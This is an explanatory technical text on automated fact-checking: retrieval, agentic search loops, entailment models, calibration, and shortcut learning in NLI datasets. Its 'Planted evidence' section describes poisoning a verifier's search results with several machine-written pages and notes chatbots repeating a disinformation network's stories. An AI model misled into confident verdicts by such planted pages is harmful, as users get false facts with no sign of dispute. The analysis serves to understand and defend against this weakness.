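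Suppose a government agency and a campaign group publish different figures for the same year's emissions. If the ranking favours the agency, its page may be the only one of the two among the final ten. The entailment model then returns a high-confidence verdict, and the user sees no sign of a dispute. The people who rated the sources have in effect settled the dispute, which is one reason critics ask who should choose the sources.

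### Planted evidence

Someone who wants a fact-checking system to accept a false claim can publish evidence for it. A page that states the claim plainly will rank well in both keyword and dense retrieval. Ten such pages on ten websites could fill all ten places in the results of a system like Ullrich and Drchal's. That system prefers varied results, which would offer some protection against copies, but it compares the pages' text, not their owners, and a language model can easily write ten different versions. A date filter doesn't help if the pages were published before the claim. Obscure subjects are the easiest targets because few legitimate pages compete with the planted ones.

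Researchers have simulated such attacks by adding fabricated documents to the collection that a verifier searches, or by altering genuine ones. Both can cause large drops in accuracy, even for verifiers that do well on clean evidence. Researchers usually assume that the attacker can get text into the collection. That is a fair assumption for the open web, where anyone can publish, but search engines filter spam, so the drop in a laboratory is weak evidence of how large the danger is in practice.

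Material that could be used in such attacks is already online. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was flooding the web with false stories and that leading chatbots were repeating some of them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) describes campaigns that used a fake research centre and fake journalists.

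Such methods are hard for source ratings to handle, though they may not have been meant to fool fact-checking software. A research centre looks like a respectable source, and an article by an invented journalist gets the score of whichever outlet publishes it. A later denial helps a verifier only if the search finds it among the pages that repeat the claim.

### Systems that search again

The methods described so far search once and judge the claim using whatever they find. Some newer systems, often called agentic, try another query if the first finds nothing useful, as a human fact-checker would. In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads the claim and either gives a verdict, if its confidence is high enough, or writes a search query. It then makes the same choice again with the search results included. The model must give a verdict when it reaches a fixed number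 of searches, and the loop ends early if it starts to produce near-identical queries.

Xie and colleagues tested FIRE mainly on statements taken from chatbots' answers. It was about as accurate as systems that follow a fixed search routine, and much cheaper. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, searches for 559 claims cost $0.20, compared with $2.93 and $3.67 for two rival systems. Forcing the model to search at least once or twice for every claim nearly doubled search costs and did not improve the verdicts.

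That result may not carry over to news. On two of the three test sets, FIRE with GPT-4o did about as well without search, so most of those claims were probably common knowledge. A claim about this morning's events is not, and a model that is confident without good reason will not look it up. Xie and colleagues examined 135 errors and found that 16 came from false information the model had retained from training. Another 30 came from missing or inaccurate outside evidence, such as a page that said the Amazon had more than 430 mammal species when the correct figure was 427.

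In DEFAME, a language model first plans a search, choosing among a web search, an image search, a search for earlier copies of a picture and a tool that guesses where a photograph was taken. The model then summarises the results, reasons about them and picks a verdict. If the verdict is *not enough information*, it plans a new search, up to three rounds in all. When Braun and colleagues allowed only one round, accuracy fell from 69.7 to 63.3 per cent on their 300 recent claims and from 59.2 to 47.7 per cent on MOCHEG, a dataset of text-only claims with evidence in both text and pictures.

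Extra rounds of search help only when the model detects that it lacks evidence. Braun and colleagues found that DEFAME sometimes wrongly accepted a claim as soon as it found a picture that matched the claim's text, even though the claim included a different picture. Searching until the first definite verdict also gives a planted page several chances to be found, and the search ends once that page has led to a verdict.

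Usmanova and colleagues tried a loop like FIRE's with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, a second search for the uncertain cases raised accuracy from 38 to 48 per cent. On 55 climate claims from social media, accuracy fell from 60 to 56 per cent, a difference of two claims. The same model had scored 81 per cent on the AVeriTeC claims with no evidence, so repeating a poor search recovered less than a quarter of the accuracy lost when evidence was added. The model may have memorised some of the fact-checks, since the claims are several years older than it is, but the comparison also shows that irrelevant passages can badly mislead a capable model.

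### Reusing fact-checkers' evidence

Published fact-checks contain evidence that a journalist has already found and weighed. In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) turned 13,106 PolitiFact articles into a searchable collection called PrimeFacts. They assumed that a sentence with a link to a listed source probably states evidence, and found 49,718 such links. A language model then rewrote each sentence to make sense on its own, changing "He took office in 2019", for example, to "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019". In a separate version, the model picked out the main evidence from the whole article without using the links.

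The rewriting made the evidence easier to find. Sahitaj and colleagues used each claim as a BM25 query and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The original sentences scored 0.43 and the rewritten ones between 0.46 and 0.59, depending on the language model. The freely chosen evidence scored between 0.78 and 0.88, though Sahitaj and colleagues suspect some of it echoes the wording of the claim. Llama 3.3 70B also became better at sorting claims into true and false, with its macro-F1 rising from 0.68 with the original sentences to 0.74 with the rewritten ones and 0.81 with the freely chosen evidence.

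These tests are easier than checking a new claim. In the search test, the correct answers were sentences from the fact-check of the claim being checked, and the verdict test used the same articles. Sahitaj and colleagues removed sentences that stated the verdict, but a journalist who had already reached that verdict chose the remaining facts. A new claim has no such article, and the tests do not show how often evidence gathered for one claim is enough to decide another.

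PrimeFacts should be most useful when someone repeats an old claim in new words, or when a new claim depends on a figure that PolitiFact has already looked up. That figure may have changed since, as the emissions total for 2017 did within months. The collection also reflects PolitiFact's choices about which facts to mention, a bias that Sahitaj and colleagues acknowledge.

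## How an entailment model judges a claim against evidence

After retrieval, a system has a claim and a few passages that may be relevant to it. An entailment model takes the claim and one passage, and calculates the probability that the passage supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. The usual design is a cross-encoder, a neural network that processes both texts together. An embedding model, which processes them separately, may show that both are about American emissions, but not whether the figures in the passage support the claim.

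DeBERTa, which Microsoft researchers published in 2020, is a popular cross-encoder. *Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2026) still used DeBERTa's third version to predict verdicts from evidence.

### Reading two texts as one sequence

DeBERTa uses the input format set by *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The software breaks the evidence and the claim into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them into one sequence: a classification marker, the evidence, a separator, the claim and another separator. Each token starts as a vector of 768 or 1,024 numbers, depending on the size of the model. A developer can also put the claim first, but must keep the same order in training and in use, because evidence can entail a claim without the claim entailing the evidence.

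The vectors then pass through 12 or 24 layers. In each layer, every token takes in information from the other tokens, including those in the other text. This step is called attention. If H is a table with one row per token, the layer calculates

Q = HW₁, K = HW₂, V = HW₃

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

W₁, W₂ and W₃ are tables of weights that the model learns in training, and d is the length of the vectors. Each entry of QKᵀ is a score for how much one token should draw on another. The softmax function turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so scores of 3, 1 and 0 become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The token's new vector is the weighted average of the rows of V. Real layers run several of these calculations in parallel and then process each token further, but tokens exchange information only through attention. Attention lets "reducing" in the claim draw on both totals in the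 evidence and, in later layers, on vectors that already combine a total with its year.

BERT adds a token's position to its vector at the start, which mixes position with meaning. He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, kept the two apart and calculated the score between tokens i and j as

score(i, j) = (qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·r(i, j) + kⱼ·s(j, i)) / √(3d)

Here q and k are the rows of Q and K and represent the tokens' content, while r and s are learned vectors that depend only on the tokens' distance and order. The first term compares the two tokens' content, and the other two relate each token's content to the distance between them. In a sentence that gives two totals and two years, distance helps the model match each total to its year.

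On MultiNLI, DeBERTa labelled 91.1 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 86.6 per cent for BERT. RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was trained on much more text, had already reached 90.2 per cent, so most of DeBERTa's gain over BERT didn't come from its new attention scores.

All three models are trained on ordinary text before any NLI pairs. Devlin and colleagues hid 15 per cent of the tokens in books and Wikipedia articles and trained BERT to predict them from the words on both sides. A model trained this way can learn that "suppresses" and "inhibits" are often interchangeable. It also learns some facts, which can interfere when the evidence contradicts them.

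### From scores to probabilities

After the last layer, the model uses only the vector of the classification marker, which has gathered information from both texts. A small final layer, the classification head, multiplies this vector h by a table of weights W to give three scores called logits:

z = Wh

With 1,024 numbers in h and three labels, W has 3,072 weights, compared with 340 million in the larger version of BERT. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that the head produces the probabilities of all the labels in a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning needs a pass for every token it writes.

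Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(label) = e^z(label) / (e^z(support) + e^z(refute) + e^z(neutral))

Suppose the evidence is a passage giving US emissions for 2007 and 2017, the claim is Morgan Griffith's sentence about reducing them, and the logits, invented for illustration, are 2.0 for support, −1.0 for refute and 0.5 for neutral. Their exponentials are 7.39, 0.37 and 1.65, which add up to 9.41. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.79, 0.04 and 0.18 (the total is 1.01 because of rounding). Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the logits. The probabilities add up to 1 for any input, so the model returns a verdict even if the passage is gibberish.

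In training, the model receives pairs that people have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts all its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln p(correct label)

The loss for this pair is 0.24 if the annotators chose *supported*, 1.74 if they chose *neutral* and 3.24 if they chose *refuted*, so it is largest when the model is confidently wrong. After BERT had learned from ordinary text, Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour on one specialised processor to train it for a task like this.

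### What the training sets teach

The labelled pairs determine what the model will accept as support. MultiNLI's crowdworkers, like SNLI's, wrote a sentence for each of the three labels. In one pair, the premise mentions 8 million in relief for emergency housing, and the hypothesis adds that the money was still not enough. The pair is labelled neutral, and a model can learn from thousands of such pairs that a text on the same subject as a claim does not necessarily support it. Williams and colleagues kept five of the ten kinds of text out of the training set to test how well a model handles unfamiliar writing. But the premises average only 22 words, so the model gets little practice at finding one relevant sentence in a long passage.

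FEVER-NLI, made from the FEVER dataset, is closer to fact-checking because it pairs short claims with Wikipedia evidence. The *not enough info* label is difficult because annotators marked no evidence for those claims, but the training pairs still need a premise. Thorne and colleagues tried using a random Wikipedia sentence, which is usually easy to recognise as irrelevant, and a sentence from the page most similar to the claim. FEVER-NLI uses the output of a working search system, described in *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018), so the model trains on the kind of search result that is related to a claim but doesn't settle it.

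To collect harder pairs for *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to fool a model. Each worker received a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis and saw the model's probabilities. If the model chose the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Other people then checked that the worker's label was correct. One passage defined melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, as opposed to ranged weapons. The model accepted the hypothesis that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat, perhaps because all the important words appear in the passage.

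After each of the first two rounds, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new pairs and had workers write pairs to fool that model. RoBERTa labelled 33 per cent of the test pairs correctly after training on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, which is no better than chance. Adding the adversarial pairs to its training data raised its score to 54 per cent. The 33 per cent score is low partly because the test contains only pairs that had fooled a similar model.

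The VitaminC dataset is used to train models to notice small changes in evidence. To build it, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, collected Wikipedia edits that changed a fact and had annotators write claims that one version supports and the other refutes. One edit raised the total sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so a claim that sales exceeded 5 million went from refuted to supported. Likewise, a claim that total emissions in 2017 exceeded 6,460 million tonnes agrees with the Environmental Protection Agency's draft report (6,472.3) but conflicts with its final report (6,456.7).

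A model trained on FEVER alone changed its verdict in only 56 per cent of cases where the evidence had changed in this way. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86 per cent. About a third of VitaminC's pairs come from FEVER claims for which annotators rewrote the Wikipedia sentence, often making it false, and the correct label is based on the rewritten sentence. Training on these pairs discourages the model from answering from memory, but it also trains the model to accept false evidence. A model that has learned to do this reliably cannot, by itself, reject a false page planted to mislead it.

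In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of training data affects a related task, checking whether summaries of news articles agree with the articles. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. Random guessing scores 50 per cent. A large BERT-type model scored 62.4 per cent when trained on SNLI's photo captions, 73.0 per cent when trained on MultiNLI, and 74.4 per cent when trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC together. Using a large model instead of a small one added only 1.3 points on average.

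Developers often train one model on several datasets. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos took a DeBERTa model already trained on MultiNLI, FEVER-NLI, Adversarial NLI and two other NLI sets, and trained it further on fact-checking data, including VitaminC and AVeriTeC.

### Combining many passages

A search usually returns several passages, but the system needs one verdict. *GEAR* (2019) describes two ways early FEVER systems reached one. The original baseline joined all the evidence into one premise, while other systems judged each passage separately and then combined the results.

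The emissions claim shows how much the rule for combining results from different passages matters. A second passage reports that carbon dioxide emissions rose in 2018. Suppose the model gives this passage logits of −0.5 for support, 1.5 for refute and 0.3 for neutral, again invented for illustration.

| | Support | Refute | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage with the 2007 and 2017 totals | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
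| Passage on the rise in 2018 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Mean of the two | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Maximum of the two | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

Averaging the scores gives a verdict of *supported*, by 0.44 to 0.37. Taking the maximum gives the same verdict, because the highest support score (0.79) exceeds the highest refute score (0.70). Neither verdict shows that the evidence is divided. A third rule could return *conflicting evidence* whenever one passage scores above 0.5 for support and another scores above 0.5 for refute, as happens here.

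That matches the annotators' verdict, but only because the invented logits treat the rise in 2018 as a refutation. A strict model would label the second passage neutral, and the rule would then return *supported*, because it detects conflicts between passages but not omissions.

The mean also works poorly when a search returns a lot of irrelevant text. If eight more passages each score 0.05 for support, 0.05 for refute and 0.90 for neutral, the means over all ten are 0.13, 0.11 and 0.76. The verdict becomes *not enough evidence*, although the two useful passages haven't changed. Taking the maximum avoids this problem, but one wrong score can then decide the verdict. If the model wrongly finds strong support or refutation in 2 per cent of irrelevant passages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error among 40 passages is 55 per cent (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). A single planted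 page can also decide the verdict under the maximum, while it would take several under the mean.

Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) used the highest support or refute score across all passages in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*. If that score exceeds 0.5, its label becomes the verdict. Otherwise, the verdict is neutral. An editor can easily check such a verdict because it comes from one identifiable passage.

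A system can also learn how to combine the scores. For each sentence in a summary, Laban and colleagues calculated an entailment probability against every sentence in the article, then counted how many probabilities fell into each of 50 equal ranges between 0 and 1. A small layer learned one weight for each range and turned the counts into a single score. Averaged over six datasets, this method's balanced accuracy was 74.4 per cent, compared with 72.1 per cent for taking the maximum. On one dataset it did almost six points worse than taking the maximum, and its scores are harder to trace to particular sentences.

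When a claim has several parts, the system must first combine the passage scores for each part, then combine the results across parts. In one example from Laban and colleagues, the best scores for the three sentences of a summary were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. Their average is 0.67, which looks like moderate support, although no sentence in the article supports the third. Using the minimum, 0.04, reflects the missing support, but one wrongly low score can then make the system reject a true claim, as with the strict rule for recombining split claims.

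### Claims that need passages read together

None of these rules works if each passage is neutral on its own, as the 2007 and 2017 totals are. If the search returned the totals as separate passages, no calculation on the two sets of probabilities could recover the support, because the probabilities don't contain the figures. The FEVER claim about the Rodney King riots has the same structure, and 12 per cent of FEVER's claims need evidence from more than one page.

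The model has to read such passages together, but joining everything the search found can cause other errors. In an example from Laban and colleagues, a model that read a whole article and its three-sentence summary at once gave entailment a probability of 0.91. When the model compared the texts sentence by sentence, it found no support for the summary's last sentence.

Schuster, Chen and colleagues tried a compromise. Their model first scored each sentence separately, then joined the strongest supporting and refuting sentences into one premise. It scored the claim against this premise twice, once with the supporting sentences first and once with the refuting sentences first, and averaged the results. They tested the method on statements about legal contracts. For a model not trained on contracts, adding the combined premise, with up to five sentences from each side, raised the average of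 the F1 scores for entailment and contradiction from 0.415 to 0.528. For a model already trained on contracts, it made almost no difference with one sentence from each side and slightly lowered the score with five.

This method doesn't fully solve the problem of the two totals. The second reading happens only if at least one sentence passes the threshold for support or refutation on its own. If the search finds only the two totals, in separate passages, the model never receives them together. A search that keeps neighbouring sentences together, or a step that writes the figures into one passage, would help more.

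### Long documents

Many cross-encoders process at most 512 tokens, fewer than most news articles contain. The simplest remedy is to cut off the rest of the article, but this may remove the decisive sentence. Raising the limit requires much more computation because attention compares every token with every other. A single input of 2,048 tokens requires about 4.2 million comparisons in each layer, while four inputs of 512 tokens require about 1 million in total.

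Systems therefore usually divide a document into windows, judge each one and combine the results. Schuster, Chen and colleagues tested this on news-style texts of more than 512 tokens with short hypotheses. The F1 score for entailment was 0.21 when the model read each document only up to its input limit, and 0.41 when it judged each sentence separately and took the maximum. Below the limit, the model performed well on premises much longer than those in its training data, so the lower score was probably due mainly to the text that was cut off.

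Splitting an article into windows can separate a sentence from the context needed to judge it. Suppose an article reads, "A post claims that the minister has resigned. This is false." If a window ends after the first sentence, the model may label it as support, because the denial is in the next window. A window that begins "It fell by 12 per cent" may be neutral to every claim, because what fell is named outside the window. Overlapping windows reduce these errors, but they count some text twice. If an article has 1,200 tokens and a 400-token window starts every 200, the windows cover the middle 800 tokens twice and the first and last 200 only once. Averaging the window scores then gives the middle more weight for no good reason. With the maximum score, more windows mean more chances of a false alarm.

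The best amount of evidence for a model to read at once depends on its training. In tests by Laban and colleagues, a model trained only on MultiNLI had a balanced accuracy of 57.4 per cent when it compared each summary sentence with the whole article. Accuracy was 71.2 per cent when the model compared each summary sentence with two article sentences at a time and the highest result was kept. With VitaminC in the training data, splitting the article no longer helped: accuracy was 73.1 per cent with the whole article and 72.5 per cent with pairs of sentences.

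Newer encoders accept much longer inputs. ModernBERT accepts up to 8,192 tokens, enough for most articles. *From RAG to Reality* (Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov, 2025) compared ModernBERT with DeBERTa at checking an AI research assistant's claims against the abstracts of scientific papers. The large ModernBERT scored 0.57 and DeBERTa scored 0.58 on weighted F1, an average in which common labels count for more. Abstracts are short, so the test gave ModernBERT little chance to benefit from its longer limit.

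### Calibration

Training does not guarantee that a verdict with a probability of 0.79 has a 79 per cent chance of being right. A model is well calibrated if its verdicts with a probability of about 0.8 are right about 80 per cent of the time. Schuster, Chen and colleagues warn that their model's scores are not calibrated, especially on texts unlike its training data. News claims are often unlike anything in an NLI dataset.

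Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 labelled claims and gets these results:

| Average probability of the chosen verdict | Claims | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 60 |

The model is overconfident by 15 percentage points in the first group and by 5 in the second. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the claims gives an expected calibration error of 0.10 (0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05). A model that was right 70 per cent of the time and always gave a probability of 0.70 would have an error of zero, so the figure does not measure accuracy.

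Temperature scaling is a common correction. The developer divides all the logits by a number T before softmax, and chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled claims not used in training. With T = 2, the logits for the passage with the two totals become 1.0, −0.5 and 0.25, and the probabilities change from 0.79, 0.04 and 0.18 to 0.59, 0.13 and 0.28. For the passage on 2018, the probability of refutation falls from 0.70 to 0.52.

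Temperature scaling never changes the most probable label for a single passage, but it can change the verdict on the claim. Suppose a system reports *conflicting evidence* only when one passage supports the claim and another refutes it, each with a probability of at least 0.6. If scaling lowers both probabilities below 0.6 and the system falls back on neutral, the verdict becomes *not enough evidence*.

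The correction also depends on how closely the claims used to choose T resemble the claims being checked. A value chosen for Wikipedia claims may be wrong for election claims, and a breaking story may resemble neither. Even if the probabilities for single passages are well calibrated, the maximum over many passages usually isn't, because it tends to select passages the model has overrated. Developers therefore need to check calibration on the final verdict, after combining the passages.

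### When to abstain

A system can withhold a verdict when its probability falls below a threshold, and pass the claim to a person. If the model in the table judges all 200 claims, it gets 140 right (70 per cent). With a threshold of 0.8, and assuming that each group's probabilities lie close to its average, it judges only the first 100 claims and gets 80 per cent of them right, leaving the other 100 to fact-checkers.

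The right threshold depends on how much worse a mistake is than a human check. If an editor considers publishing a wrong verdict ten times as bad as having a person check the claim, the system should publish only when 10 × (1 − p) is less than 1, that is, when p is above 0.9. This works only if p is well calibrated. The overconfident model in the table would publish its verdicts at 0.95, but 20 per cent of them are wrong, so publishing one is on average twice as bad as having a person check it.

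Thresholds also need adjusting for different material. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of their six datasets, using labelled examples from that dataset. A newsroom that starts covering a new subject has no such examples at first.

Abstaining is different from returning *not enough evidence*. Probabilities of 0.05 for support, 0.05 for refutation and 0.90 for not enough evidence mean that the model classifies the passage as uninformative. Probabilities of 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05 mean that it treats the passage as relevant but rates support and refutation as almost equally likely. The rule that Schuster, Chen and colleagues used labels both cases neutral, since neither support nor refutation exceeds 0.5. A fact-checker would want to know which case applies, because the first claim needs another search, while the second needs someone to read the passage carefully.

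A single threshold for all verdicts may also be too crude. Galimzianova and colleagues examined a DeBERTa model's mistakes on 360 claims. In about a third of the mistakes, the model had labelled a claim as entailed when the evidence did not settle it. A higher threshold for *supported* than for *refuted* would catch some of these errors, but it would also lead to more abstentions on true claims.

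### Sorting the evidence before the verdict

Another design uses a large language model to read individual passages and a smaller model to reach the verdict. In *Entailed Opinion Matters* (Kumar, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the large language model first sorts the evidence sentences into those that support the claim and those that refute it, then writes a short justification for each side. The smaller model, either RoBERTa or the similar XLNet, predicts the verdict from the claim and both justifications.

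For the emissions claim, one justification would cite the fall between 2007 and 2017, and the other would cite the rise in 2018. The smaller model would receive this conflict as text rather than as two sets of probabilities, and could learn from training examples that such conflicts often go with a label such as *half-true*. The justifications are also short enough to fit within the smaller model's input limit, even when the list of evidence is long.

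Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of claims with evidence attached. RAW-FC has 2,012 claims and three labels, and LIAR-RAW has 12,590 claims and six labels, from *true* to *pants-fire*. With justifications written by Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, the method reached a macro-F1 of 0.88 on RAW-FC, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier method. On LIAR-RAW, it reached 0.54, compared with 0.42.

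The separate justifications and the trained smaller model both seem to matter. When Llama wrote a single overall account of the evidence on RAW-FC, RoBERTa scored 0.49. When Llama chose the verdict from the two justifications without further training, it scored 0.35, lower than the 0.54 it scored by reading the evidence directly. Removing the supporting justification cut RoBERTa's score from 0.88 to 0.77, and removing the refuting one cut it to 0.80. With only the claim, RoBERTa scored 0.46.

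The results depend heavily on which language model writes the justifications. On RAW-FC, RoBERTa scored 0.83 with justifications from Mistral 7B, 0.71 with Qwen2.5 7B and 0.49 with Gemma 7B. RoBERTa receives only the justifications, so it can't detect when the language model has left out a sentence or put it in the wrong group. The two groups, supporting and refuting, also leave no place for irrelevant evidence, which a three-label entailment model would mark as neutral.

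Some of the accuracy may not come from the evidence. If one side has no evidence, the language model writes that side's justification from its parametric knowledge, the information it learned in training. On LIAR-RAW claims with no evidence, the method still had a macro-F1 of 0.48, not far below its overall 0.54. The claims are older than Llama 3.1, so the model's training data may have included the fact-checks. Kumar and colleagues also used the evidence supplied with each dataset, so the scores don't show how well the method would work with passages from a live search.

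## Where entailment models go wrong

An entailment model can do well on a test without comparing the claim with the evidence. Its training pairs contain other clues to the right label, such as certain words in the claim or a large overlap between the two texts, and training rewards any clue that works. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Ordinary test scores don't reveal it, because test pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs and contain the same clues.

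### Guessing from the claim alone

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on ten NLI datasets without showing it the premises. If predicting the labels required comparing the two texts, the classifier could do no better than always giving the most common label. It was right 69 per cent of the time on SNLI, against 34 per cent for that baseline, and 56 per cent on MultiNLI, against 35 per cent. It beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets, and on one of them it also beat the best published model. The largest gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, whose crowdworkers wrote a hypothesis for each label and probably repeated certain wording for each one.

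Annotators wrote the claims in FEVER. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on these claims without any evidence. It labelled 61.7 per cent correctly, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing, and came within about eight points of a leading system that used the evidence. In the training set, 83 per cent of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, as were 88 per cent of the occurrences of "failed to".

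BERT had already been trained on Wikipedia, so it might have learned some of the answers there. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler model twice, once with word vectors learned from a large body of text and once with random vectors, which contain no knowledge of the world. The model scored 57.3 per cent with the learned vectors and 54.1 per cent with the random ones, so most of the advantage over guessing came from wording.

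They then built a test on which wording is useless. For each of 239 FEVER pairs, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that contradicted the originals, and combined them in all four ways:

| Claim | Evidence: Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Roth is an American actor and director |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor | Supported | Refuted |
| Tim Roth is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

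The new test set pairs each claim once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so a model that reads only the claim scores 50 per cent. The leading system fell from 81.8 per cent on FEVER's supported and refuted claims to 58.7 per cent on the new pairs, and BERT fell from 86.2 to 58.3. Shortcuts based on the claim alone may not explain the whole drop, because much of the new evidence is false and a model that relies on remembered facts also makes errors.

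Claims from real speakers contain different clues. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) compares RoBERTa's accuracy with and without a second text alongside the claim. On FEVER, where the second text was evidence, it raised accuracy from 61.5 to 88.9 per cent. On two collections of real claims, RoBERTa did better with the claim alone, partly because the second text was often not evidence. The problem has persisted with newer models. In 2026, Usmanova and colleagues found that claim-only classifiers beat language models that were given retrieved evidence on social media posts about the climate.

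### Mistaking shared words for support

"The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models accept such pairs because the words match. They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates to test three shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Pair that the shortcut gets wrong | BERT's accuracy on such pairs |
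|---|---|---|
| Accept any sentence made of the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 16% |
| Accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 4% |
| Accept any complete clause from the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 16% |

Guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The same model, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84 per cent on MultiNLI's own test and at least 95 per cent on the template pairs where the shortcuts give the right answer. Crowdworkers averaged 76 per cent, so the sentences are tricky for people too, but their mistakes, unlike the model's, were spread about equally between pairs where the shortcuts work and pairs where they fail.

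MultiNLI encourages models to rely on word overlap, since 2,158 of its training pairs fit that shortcut and only 261 break it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs from their templates to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. It did less well when they left some templates out, and still got every pair of one withheld type wrong. This weakness matters more in fact-checking, because a search engine favours passages that share the claim's words.

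A much newer model showed a similar problem after training. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on numerical claims paired with evidence. The trained model accepted 96 per cent of the true claims in a test set, but when the researchers altered the numbers to make those claims false, it rejected only 9 per cent of them. Before training, it had rejected 63 per cent of the altered claims.

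### Training on evidence that changes

VitaminC attacks both shortcuts by pairing a claim with two nearly identical pieces of evidence. One of its Wikipedia edits updated a sentence about the coronavirus in Germany:

- Before: there have been 349 confirmed cases and 16 recoveries.
- After: there have been 444 confirmed cases and 16 recoveries.

From 304,671 edited sentences, annotators picked out 107,056 in which the edit changed a fact. Where possible, they wrote two opposing claims for each edit, which yielded 325,724 pairs of claims and evidence. Schuster and colleagues asked annotators to avoid copying exact figures, so they would write "more than 400" instead of "444". The claim that Germany has had more than 400 confirmed cases conflicts with the sentence before the edit and follows from the sentence after it, although the claim's wording and its overlap with the evidence are the same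 in both cases.

Besides making models more likely to change their verdicts when the evidence changed, VitaminC improved accuracy on other tests. Schuster and colleagues added it to the FEVER training data of a large ALBERT model, a relative of BERT. Accuracy rose from 73 to 81 per cent on claims written to fool FEVER systems, and from 87 to 95 per cent on the symmetric test. It fell by less than half a point on FEVER itself. The symmetric result slightly overstates the improvement, because the rewritten FEVER pairs in VitaminC were built the same way as that test. On Adversarial NLI, accuracy rose only from 36 to 40 per cent, so removing these shortcuts did not remove most of the difficulty.

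Newer models do fairly well without training on VitaminC. Aarnes and Setty tested Qwen3-8B on 5,227 VitaminC cases in which only a number in the evidence changes. The model gave the right verdict for both versions 84 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent after training on VitaminC.

### Numbers and units

*QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) collects 15,514 claims about quantities and dates from 45 fact-checking organisations. One claim is that under a Republican tax plan, US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794. The evidence mentions the same average increase of $794 for households earning up to $86,100, but this applies to only 8 million of nearly 122 million households, and the claim is false.

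Entailment models also go wrong when a claim and its evidence define a term differently. One claim puts unemployment in Ohio at 7.2 per cent, but at over 10 per cent when people who have stopped looking for work are counted. A model that compares "over 10 per cent" with the official rate will wrongly find a contradiction, because the two figures measure different things.

The best of the original QuanTemp baselines had a macro-F1 of 58.3 on the labels *true*, *false* and *conflicting*. The CheckThat! competition repeated the task with new test claims, and the best scores were 59.5 in English and 50.3 in Spanish (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims*). Only one of the ten English teams beat the organisers' strongest baseline, and the difference was not statistically significant. The last team scored 25.6, the same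 as a program that always answers "false".

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) isolated how models handle numbers by changing the figures in true QuanTemp claims to make the claims false, then giving models the altered claims with the evidence. In 2026 they repeated the test with newer models and a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained on altered claims.

| Change to a true claim | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3-8B, retrained |
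|---|---|---|---|
| "12" becomes "fifteen" | 86% | 86% | 96% |
| "1,025 dollars" becomes "about 1200 dollars" | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| "25 percent" becomes "between 30 and 40 percent" | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| "100,000" becomes "423,823" | 89% | 90% | 100% |
| "4%" becomes "-4%" | 33% | 39% | 98% |
| "100,000" becomes a row of hash signs | 20% | 17% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of false claims that a model rejected. GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 74 per cent, but much of the shortfall comes from the last two rows, which cover changes seldom seen in news claims. On the more natural changes, it still missed roughly one false claim in ten, little better than GPT-5. It also rejected 22 per cent of the unaltered true claims.

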